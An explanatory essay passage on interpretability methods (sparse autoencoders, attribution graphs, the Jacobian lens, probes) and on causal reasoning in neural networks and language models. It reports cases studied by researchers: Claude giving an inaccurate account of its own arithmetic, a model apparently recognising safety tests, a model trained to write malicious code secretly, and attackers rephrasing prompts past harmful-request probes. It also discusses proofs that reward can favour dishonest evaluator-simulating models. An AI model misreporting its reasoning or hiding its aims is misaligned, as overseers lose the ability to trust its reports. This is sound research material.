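A sparse autoencoder tries to find the concepts without a list of them. It is a second network, trained on recordings of the first network's activity $x$. It calculates a strength $f_i \ge 0$ for each of a large number of candidate features, then rebuilds the activity as $\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the feature's pattern across the neurons, scaled to length 1. Training minimises

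$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises active features, which pushes most strengths to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active.

This loss does not measure whether the features match the concepts the network uses. In the example, a Texas feature and an addition feature, each at strength 1, together rebuild the mixed text perfectly, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature for "addition in Texas", pointing along (0.5, 0.87), also rebuilds it perfectly, with a penalty of only $\lambda$. If the two subjects often occur together, training can favor the merged feature even if the network handles them separately. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025),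 which used a related method, reports features that combined several concepts. One that responded to law and government in Texas became active in a question about the state capital, where the law was hardly relevant.

### From features to an attribution graph

A list of active features does not explain how they produce an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps with a cross-layer transcoder in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Its loss also combines an error term with a penalty on active features, but it learns to predict what the network's neurons contribute to the computation instead of reproducing their activity. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to all later ones. Substituting these features for the neurons gives a replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues built one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

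For a single prompt, the researchers freeze the attention pattern, which determines how much information the model moves from each word to the others. The direct influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

If a source feature has a strength of 2 and its connection to a target has a weight of 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to the target's input. The total input is the sum of these contributions. An attribution graph shows the features as points and the contributions as arrows, running from the words of the prompt to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the features that have little influence on the output. The smaller graph typically keeps a tenth of the points and explains 80% of the behaviour that the full graph did. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

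The graph describes the replacement model, so its steps are only hypotheses about the original. Lindsey and colleagues tested one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a prompt that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features in the original model with California features, it answered "Sacramento", so the answer depended on an intermediate step for the state.

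The researchers also gave the model a description of a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen. The model had to choose one further symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances. In the graph, this choice came through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead asked about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. A physician could use an explanation like this because it names the suspected diagnosis and has experimental support.

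### How Claude added 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. In the attribution graph, one path estimated the sum. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. A second path found the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths determine the answer, since 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

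Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. Its account of the last digit partly matches the graph, but the graph showed it estimating the size of the sum instead of carrying the 1. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to add from training on correct sums, and separately learned to describe addition by imitating explanations that people had written.

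The model wrote this account after answering, so the text, unlike a chain of thought written beforehand, could not have affected the sum. The account is plausible and arithmetically correct, so a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

The last-digit feature was also active in some texts that did not look like arithmetic. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which means adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the original model uses the feature to calculate.

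### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the method captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In another medical case, the model suggested asking a man with swollen ankles about chest pain. That question helps distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery, but the researchers could not determine from the graph whether the model had compared the two diagnoses.

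Some of the gaps come from the replacement model. When Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models on a smaller network, the largest one chose the same next token as the original network on 50% of prompts, excluding easy ones. To study a single prompt, researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly. Nobody can interpret these terms, and two models can produce the same outputs by different mechanisms.

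Because the attention pattern is frozen, the graph also can't show why the model moved information between words, only what information it moved. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a method for identifying the signals that make the model attend from one word to another, without using a replacement model.

Lindsey and colleagues warn against using their method to certify that a model is safe, because it could easily miss the computation that matters. Finding no sign of deception with a method that gives insight into a quarter of prompts is only weak evidence that there is none.

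### When several circuits explain the same answer

A circuit is a group of connected parts of a network that carries out some function. Almost every prompt that Lindsey and colleagues studied involved several paths at once. In the Dallas question, for example, there was a shortcut to "Austin" as well as the path through Texas.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses logic gates to describe how a model's parts combine to produce an answer. Parts joined by an AND gate are all necessary and often perform different functions, while parts joined by an OR gate are typically backups for the same function. Suppose paths A and B can each produce the right answer alone. Removing only one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so a search that keeps only the parts whose individual removal changes the answer would discard both. Switching everything off and then restoring either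 path brings the answer back, so two researchers could publish different circuits that both pass this test.

A hospital could face the same problem with a classifier that can recognise pneumonia patients from either a lung shadow or a hospital tag on the X-ray. Removing the tag from an X-ray that shows both may not change the score, so the hospital might conclude that the tag has no influence, even though it would determine the output for a patient without a shadow. A claim that one circuit explains an answer is therefore incomplete unless the researchers have also looked for other circuits that could produce the same answer.

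### Concepts a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a different approach in July 2026. They looked for the part of a model's activity that it could put into words. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change in the activity $h_\ell$ affects the activity in the final layer, from which the model calculates its next token. They averaged this effect over present and later positions $t'$ in a thousand texts:

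$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying the activity by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens. The averaging picks out concepts the model could mention in many contexts, even if it does not mention them in this one.

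When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the ant pattern, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

The lens patterns account for no more than 10% of a model's activity in any layer, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the rest of the activity could have the same effect. They built a representation of each concept without the lens, split it into the part that lens patterns could reproduce (the readable part) and the remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part. The table shows how often a swap put the new item among the model's five most likely responses when it was asked to name something it was thinking of, such as a sport, and how often a swap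 produced the expected new answer to a two-step question.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Lens patterns | 88% | 60% |
| Readable part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

The remainder's 28% fell to 6% when the researchers kept the swap from affecting the readable part in later layers. The naming result follows partly from the method, since they defined the lens by its effect on words. The two-step result is stronger evidence, because the intermediate concept never had to appear in the text.

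However, much of what a model does doesn't depend on the readable part of its computation. In one experiment, researchers swapped a model's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it processed a Spanish passage. When the model had to name the language, it answered "French", and when it had to name a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A model can therefore use different internal representations to answer questions about a text and to continue it.

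A task that required counting gave a similar result. When the model continued a passage whose lines were about equal in length, it broke the lines in the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the model had to say how long the lines were. Swapping them changed its answer from 46 to 65, but a swap during the continuation did not move the line breaks. An inspector who used only the lens would have missed the count that controlled the line breaks.

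Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the ten strongest lens patterns at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero in the strongest version. Accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions and text classification hardly changed. On school mathematics, accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, which supports the view that models depend on their chain of thought for hard problems. Anthropic wrote in its summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which seems too broad because the model could still answer exam questions almost as well as before.

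The lens can reveal things that a model leaves out of its text. During some safety tests, the lens's output included the words "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised that it was being tested. For a model trained to write malicious code, the output included "secretly" and "trick". The researchers already knew what that model had learned, so this result does not show how well the lens would expose an unknown aim. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

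Outside scrutiny of the study is at an early stage. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and their questions to Anthropic led to some changes before publication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Testing whether a model can report its own state

A model's report about its internal state is hard to check unless someone knows what the state is, so Jack Lindsey of Anthropic created the state himself in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the activity associated with a concept, added it to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings.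 This suggests that some models can report, though not reliably, an internal state that they could not have inferred from the text.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test with lens patterns. When they injected the pattern for "lightning" while the model processed the user's message, the model later named lightning as the thought it had detected. Across concepts, it named the injected one in most trials. Injecting only the readable part of a separately built pattern for a concept worked nearly as well, but injecting the rest of that pattern rarely worked, even at several times the strength.

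This success rate is not comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because Gurnee and colleagues began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. When nothing was injected, the most likely next word was "elephant". Their test shows that a model can name an injected concept, but not that it can tell whether one has been injected. The result may also help explain the false account of 36 + 59. If the estimate of size never entered the readable part, the model could not report it and might have described the textbook method instead. This is a guess, since the two studies used different models.

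### Training a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a model to report its knowledge honestly, including facts that its developers cannot check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves that no training method can guarantee success if it depends only on the model's behaviour.

One approach represents the situation as a diagram of variables and the causal links between them, including the model's answer and its reward. A variable is latent if the developers cannot observe it, so the reward cannot depend on it directly. An answer is honest if it is the most probable one according to the model's own representation of the world, so an honest answer can be false. An evaluation simulator instead gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider true.

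Suppose an engineer labels 10,000 programs as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes. An honest model and an evaluation simulator would both match every label. If a later program has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find, an honest model that has detected the fault will report it, while the simulator will call the program correct. The labels did not favour either model, just as training in CoinRun did not favour "get the coin" over "move right" when the coin was always at the far right.

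The theorem generalises this case under three main conditions:

- The evaluator rewards the answer that it considers most probable.
- It makes no mistakes on the training distributions but would make some elsewhere.
- The training method has no preference among models that perform optimally on the training distributions.

Training may then produce the simulator. A second theorem covers an evaluator that makes predictable mistakes during training. If a panel of radiologists always misses pneumonia hidden behind the heart, an honest model loses reward on those X-rays, while a simulator does not. Every model that earns the maximum reward is then dishonest. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because a model cannot learn to predict them.

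"Impossibility" here means that developers cannot be certain of getting an honest model. The theorem does not give the probability of getting a simulator, which could be small. It depends mostly on its third condition, which real training probably does not meet, since the starting weights and the ease of learning a rule also affect what a model learns. Experiments are needed to find out whether these factors favour honesty. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. An advanced model might not share people's concepts, which would make it difficult even to define an honest answer.

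The proof does not cover methods that look inside the network, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback during training. This would work only if the interpretability tool stayed accurate on cases that people cannot check.

### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

The simplest tool for reading a network's internal activity is a probe, a small classifier trained on that activity. To detect harmful requests, for example, developers record the activity for prompts they have already labelled and fit a formula that separates the harmful ones from the rest. A probe can show that information is present in the activity, but not that the network uses it.

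Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025) that sparse autoencoders made probes less reliable. Researchers had hoped for the opposite, because a probe built on a few meaningful features might avoid relying on coincidences in its training data. Ordinary probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on prompts unlike those they were trained on. Probes limited to a few autoencoder features could fit the training data but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result counts against the assumption that features with readable labels generalise better, though it does not rule out using sparse autoencoders to explore what a network represents.

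Ordinary probes have trouble with other shifts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A basic probe averages a score over all $n$ tokens in the prompt:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the activity at token $j$ and $w$ is the probe's learned weights. Existing probe designs trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Averaging may be one reason. Suppose the 20 tokens of a harmful request score +10 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 1.2, so a probe that flags any average above zero catches the request. In a 10,000-token prompt, the average is −0.98, so the probe misses it.

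Kramár and colleagues designed probes that score a prompt by its highest-scoring tokens instead of the average across all tokens, so that harmless text cannot dilute the signal. These probes did better on long prompts, but handling a wider range of shifts also required more varied training data. Having a language model check the roughly 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain reduced errors further, and took a small fraction of the computation needed to have that model check every prompt. Google now uses probes informed by this work in Gemini. None of these measures helped much against attackers who kept changing their prompts until one got past the probe.

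## Whether both weaknesses come from missing causal knowledge

So far, poor performance in new situations and poor explanations have looked like separate problems with separate remedies. Pearl traces both to the lack of a causal model, a representation of which variables influence which that can predict the effects of interventions. His argument has three steps:

- Statistical associations cannot answer questions about what an action would do, or about what would have happened otherwise.
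- Learning systems optimise some property of the data they observe, so they learn only associations.
- Such systems therefore cannot reason about new actions or give causal explanations.

### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Information from one level can answer questions at that level or below, but not above it.

| Level | Question about a drug | Notation |
|---|---|---|
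| Association | How often do patients who take it recover? | $P(y \mid x)$ |
| Intervention | How many would recover if everyone took it? | $P(y \mid do(x))$ |
| Counterfactual | Would this patient, who took it and did not recover, have recovered without it? | $P(y_{x'} \mid x, y')$ |

Suppose a drug helps 80% of young patients and 40% of old ones to recover, and half of a hospital's patients are young. Its physicians have prescribed the drug mostly to the young, who make up 90% of those treated. The records show that 76% of treated patients recovered, but if every patient took the drug, only 60% would recover. The 76% correctly describes the association in the records, but it is the wrong prediction for treating everyone, because age affects both who takes the drug and who recovers.

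An analyst who knows this, and knows that nothing else affects both, can get the right answer from the same records:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

Here $z$ is the age group. The formula depends on the assumption about age. In an example with the same structure, Pearl notes that the data can neither confirm nor refute this kind of assumption.

A randomised trial would measure the 60% directly, but it could not settle the counterfactual question. Suppose 60% of patients recover with the drug and 60% recover without it. The drug may do nothing, in which case a treated patient who failed to recover would have failed anyway. Or it may cure the 40% of patients who would otherwise have stayed ill and keep ill another 40% who would otherwise have recovered, in which case every treated patient who failed to recover would have recovered without it. Both possibilities produce the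 same trial results, and nobody can treat a patient and then rerun the same illness without treatment.

### Predicting results at another hospital

A causal model can also carry a result from one place to another, which researchers call transport. It splits the joint probability into one factor for each variable, given that variable's causes:

$$P(z, x, y) = P(z)\,P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

Prescribing the drug to everyone changes only the middle factor. Moving to a second hospital where a fifth of the patients are young changes $P(z)$ and, if its physicians prescribe differently, $P(x \mid z)$. If the drug works as well as before within each age group, the expected recovery rate when everyone takes it is

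$$0.2 \times 80\% + 0.8 \times 40\% = 48\%$$

A system that had learned only the 60% from the first hospital would be 12 points too high.

The arithmetic is the same as in reweighting training data for covariate shift, but the causal model adds a reason to reweight by age. Now suppose both hospitals give every patient the drug and record whether the fever has gone by the third day. At the first hospital, the fever has gone in half of the patients. Of these, 80% recover, compared with 40% of the rest, so 60% recover overall. The second hospital records only a fifth of its patients as free of fever. If this is because the drug breaks fewer fevers there, 48% will recover. If it is because the hospital's thermometers read too high, 60% will still recover. The records are the same in both cases but the correct predictions differ, which is why Pearl holds that associations alone cannot identify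 what has changed.

Pearl's own conditions limit how much a causal model can do here. Someone must still find out which part of the environment changed, and a wrong model that fits the data as well as the right one can lead to large errors. Pearl also exempts prediction, diagnosis and recognition from the limits he describes. By his account, a pneumonia classifier therefore doesn't need a causal model to diagnose patients at the hospital where it was trained, but it does need one when the environment changes.

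### What coping with new conditions requires

A neural network might cope with new conditions without any causal knowledge, for instance because its design happens to favour rules that carry over. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that for a wide range of changes it cannot. In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a payoff, called utility. Its regret $\delta$ is how much less utility it gets on average than the best possible policy:

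$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The decision does not change the environment in any way that affects the utility. This holds for a diagnosis, but not for a treatment.
- The best policy depends on the environment, so no single rule is best everywhere.
- The agent has low regret after any change to a variable that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value, and after any random mixture of such changes. The agent may know which change took place.

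In almost all such environments, the agent's decisions then determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. When regret is small, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and at zero regret the model is exact. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to achieve low regret.

Decisions can reveal the model behind them. Suppose a doctor scores a point for each correct diagnosis, so she calls a patient ill when the chance of illness is above 50%. Normally a share $p$ of patients are ill. If an outbreak infects a known share $q$ of all patients at random, the share who are ill becomes $q + (1-q)p$. If the doctor makes the best decisions and switches from "healthy" to "ill" when $q$ passes 37.5%, she must be using a $p$ of 20%, whether or not she could state that number. Richens and Everitt use switching points of this kind to recover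 the whole model, including which variables cause which.

The theorem applies to any architecture or training method, and it supports Pearl's view that associations are not enough. It also weakens his conclusion, because training may produce the causal model he says is missing. Richens and Everitt argue that rewarding an agent across many environments favours learning a causal model, though this does not guarantee success. If two causal models fit the training data equally well, the agent cannot tell which is right. For example, X-rays and diagnoses from one hospital may fit both a model in which the disease causes the shadow and one in which the shadow causes the disease.

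The theorem concerns robustness, not adaptation. An agent that can experiment in a new environment, as Astra did to work out the rules of its games, may start without a causal model and build one. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with a very wide range of changes. An agent that copes with fewer may have learned only part of the causal model, so a classifier trained at one hospital could work at a similar one with little causal knowledge.

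Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about new goals in a familiar environment. They consider agents that can observe the whole environment and pursue sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals. If the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, its choices determine the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

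$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

When the probability is 50% and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most 11 percentage points for an agent that can handle 51 sub-goals and at most 3 points for one that can handle 501. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned these probabilities at all.

New goals require less causal knowledge than new environments. An agent that knows how each treatment affects a patient's temperature and pulse together can plan without knowing whether fever raises the pulse. It would need to know whether fever raises the pulse if a new drug lowered only the fever. Richens and colleagues also caution that their proof shows only that the agent's policy contains a model. The proof doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or establish what the agent can be said to know.

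### Data that describe experiments

Pearl anticipated the objection that modern training does more than fit curves, and replied that the training objective makes no difference as long as it refers only to observed data. But the content of the data matters. Hospital records contain associations, while medical journals also report the results of randomised trials, and language models learn from both.

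By 2023 Pearl had accepted this point. Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked him whether learning systems were still confined to association. He answered that the restrictions no longer held for text, because text can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. He had asked ChatGPT about a prisoner shot by two riflemen who both fire on a captain's signal. After some prompting, it correctly explained that the prisoner would still have died if one of them had not fired. Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model, and predicted that it would need the same prompting for a vaccination problem with the same structure.

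He placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". He told Mackenzie that a chess program can learn from its own interventions that one move works better than another, but cannot infer anything about a move it hasn't tried, or about the combined effect of two actions. This is true of a program that only records how well each move has worked, but not of an agent that learns to predict what its actions will do, as Astra did when it wrote programs to model its games.

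In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) offer a more sceptical account of why language models answer causal questions correctly. A person could learn that altitude lowers temperature by measuring both on many mountains, or by reading it in an encyclopedia. A language model has only the written statement, so it learns an association between pieces of text, in which certain causal claims tend to follow certain questions. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a model gives the right causal answer only when the fact was in its training data and repeating it lowers the training loss.

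They acknowledge that most of this is nearly impossible to verify, and one of their own tests counts against the strict version. They asked about causal chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, which no training text could have supplied facts about. GPT-3 answered none of the six questions correctly, while GPT-4 answered all six. GPT-4 could still have learned from text how such chains work in general, but people also learn rules of inference from books, so this would not distinguish it from a human reader.

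*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* reports that methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outperformed earlier algorithms on causal tasks. These results don't settle the dispute, because a model could get high scores on familiar subjects by recall, by reasoning or by both.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, avoided this ambiguity by controlling all of the training text. They created 59,049 causal systems with four variables each and trained a transformer from scratch to predict the next token in text about them. The text contained either noisy measurements of a system, often taken after an intervention on one or two variables, or worked answers to counterfactual questions about it. For 1,000 of the systems, the training text included only measurements.

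The network answered counterfactual questions about those 1,000 systems with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the overall average. It had therefore combined what it learned about each system with a general method of inference. The researchers could also read many of the causal connections from the network's internal activity with accuracy well above chance. In the example they present, they altered this activity to add one connection, and the network then gave the correct answers for the altered system.

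This refutes the claim that a network trained only to predict its data cannot learn to use a causal model. The result is consistent with Pearl's mathematics, because the training text described interventions and contained tens of thousands of worked systems. Real text is less orderly than that. According to *CausalNTP* (2026), ordinary next-token training does not reliably teach a model to predict a variable from its causes alone, whether the training text lists causes before effects or uses some other order. Predictions get worse when the variables appear in a different order from the one used in training. *CausalNTP* proposes a modified training objective to correct this.

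### Recent tests of causal reasoning

*CLADDER*, a widely used test, has more than 10,000 questions covering all three of Pearl's levels, with correct answers calculated by software. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that each question supplies the causal graph and the numbers. The test therefore measures whether a system can calculate with a causal model it is given, not whether it can find one.

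*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested models on newly generated questions of this type. GPT-4 from 2023 scored 71.0%, and GPT-5.2, run without its medium reasoning setting, scored 76.3%. The gain is small for more than two years of development, although longer reasoning might have increased it.

*Caliper* (2026) tests the parrot account more directly. It replaces variable names with anonymous labels, which leaves the calculation unchanged but removes anything a model might recall about the variables. Across five models, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points on intervention questions but only 2.7 points on counterfactual questions. On intervention questions, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 61.8% to 52.0% and Mistral-7B from 58.4% to 51.2%. These questions have yes-or-no answers, so the two small models did hardly better than guessing without the familiar names.

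Larger models do much better, but they have not matched people on causal questions about a given text. In *METER* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro answered 81.9% of intervention questions and 73.1% of counterfactual questions correctly, while people answered 92.8% and 91.0%. The model's lower score on counterfactual questions fits Pearl's ordering. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), six models wrote open-ended accounts of how events would have unfolded under a changed premise. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1.

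All of these models came before Astra, so the scores may understate what current systems can do. They are already too high to fit Pearl's 2019 claim that statistical learners could not even express such questions. They fit better with the idea that these models learned some causal reasoning from text and apply it unevenly.

### Training for causal features

Developers could also try to make a network learn causes without naming any variables in advance. Invariant risk minimisation does this by comparing several settings, such as hospitals or photo collections. Its reasoning is that a cause should predict its effect in the same way everywhere, while a coincidence should not. If $\Phi$ computes the features, $w$ is the final classifier and $R_e$ is the average loss in setting $e$, training looks for

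$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ is the best classifier on } \Phi \text{ in every setting } e$$

In the example of waterbirds and landbirds, suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the pictures in one collection and 85% in another, while the bird's appearance gives the right answer in 90% of both. A classifier that uses the background should be 95% confident in the first collection and 85% confident in the second, so no single classifier of this kind is best in both. A classifier that uses the bird's appearance should be 90% confident in each. The condition therefore allows a classifier to use the bird's appearance but not the background.

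The method fails when the training collections do not vary in the right way. If the background matched the bird in 95% of the photographs in both collections, it would satisfy the condition and predict the label with lower error than the bird's appearance. If one collection had blurrier photographs, the bird's appearance would be less reliable there, and the condition would reject the right feature. As with Group DRO, a flexible network can also satisfy the condition by memorising its training photographs.

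Invariant risk minimisation showed no general benefit in the comparisons by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz and by Koh and colleagues. These results are evidence against this method of finding causes, but not against the usefulness of causal knowledge.

Researchers also hoped that a causal model, even if it needed correction in a new setting, would adapt faster than other models. Suppose a disease causes a shadow in 90% of ill patients, and 10% of healthy patients have a similar shadow. A model that follows the causal direction stores the rate of the disease and the chance of a shadow with and without it. If the disease rate falls from 50% to 5%, only one of these three numbers changes. A model built in the opposite direction stores the rate of shadows and the chance of disease with and without one. The rate of shadows falls from 50% to 14%, the chance of disease with a shadow from 90% to 32%, and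 the chance of disease without one from 10% to 0.6%, so all three numbers need correction.

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found that this reasoning holds when the cause changes. If each variable has $K$ possible values, a model that treats the effect as the cause starts at least $K$ times as far from its new optimum as the correct model does, measured by squared distance between parameters. When the change acts directly on the effect instead, as when a faulty scanner adds shadows at random, the wrong model can start closer and learn faster.

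In simulations with 20 values per variable, the wrong model adapted faster after such changes under one of two ways of generating the data. The causal model was still faster when Le Priol and colleagues averaged over both kinds of change. The study covers only pairs of variables and models that fit the original data perfectly, so it cannot show how often a large network would benefit, but it does show that the causal model does not always adapt fastest.

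### Having a causal model and reporting it

Causal knowledge is less directly connected to explanation. A causal model of lung disease could help a physician understand what caused the shadow on an X-ray. But if she asks why the classifier gave the X-ray a high score, she is asking about a different system. The disease model has no variable for the classifier's score, so it could be complete and correct without showing that the classifier had used a hospital tag.

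Pearl's levels are still useful for that second question, whether the score would have been lower without the tag. The question is counterfactual, and a network, unlike a patient, can be run again with the tag removed and everything else unchanged. The direct testing that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend can therefore answer it without any causal model inside the classifier.

Richens and Everitt are more optimistic, and suggest that people could extract an understandable causal model from any sufficiently robust agent. Their method would need the agent's decisions under a very large number of changes to its environment. It would show what those decisions imply about the world, but not how the agent computed them. They mention AlphaFold as a warning, because it predicts protein structures accurately, but a study they cite found that it had not improved understanding of how proteins fold.

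A system may also use a causal model that it cannot describe. The network in Butkus and Kriegeskorte's experiment had learned to answer questions about each system but not to describe it, so the researchers had to train decoders to find the causal connections. Claude 3.5 Haiku could write fluent explanations, but it added numbers by one method and then described the one taught in school. Conversely, a language model can correctly state that altitude lowers temperature but fail to use that fact when it plans a journey. Better causal knowledge might therefore make a pneumonia classifier more reliable at the second hospital, but the physician there could still receive a score without an explanation.
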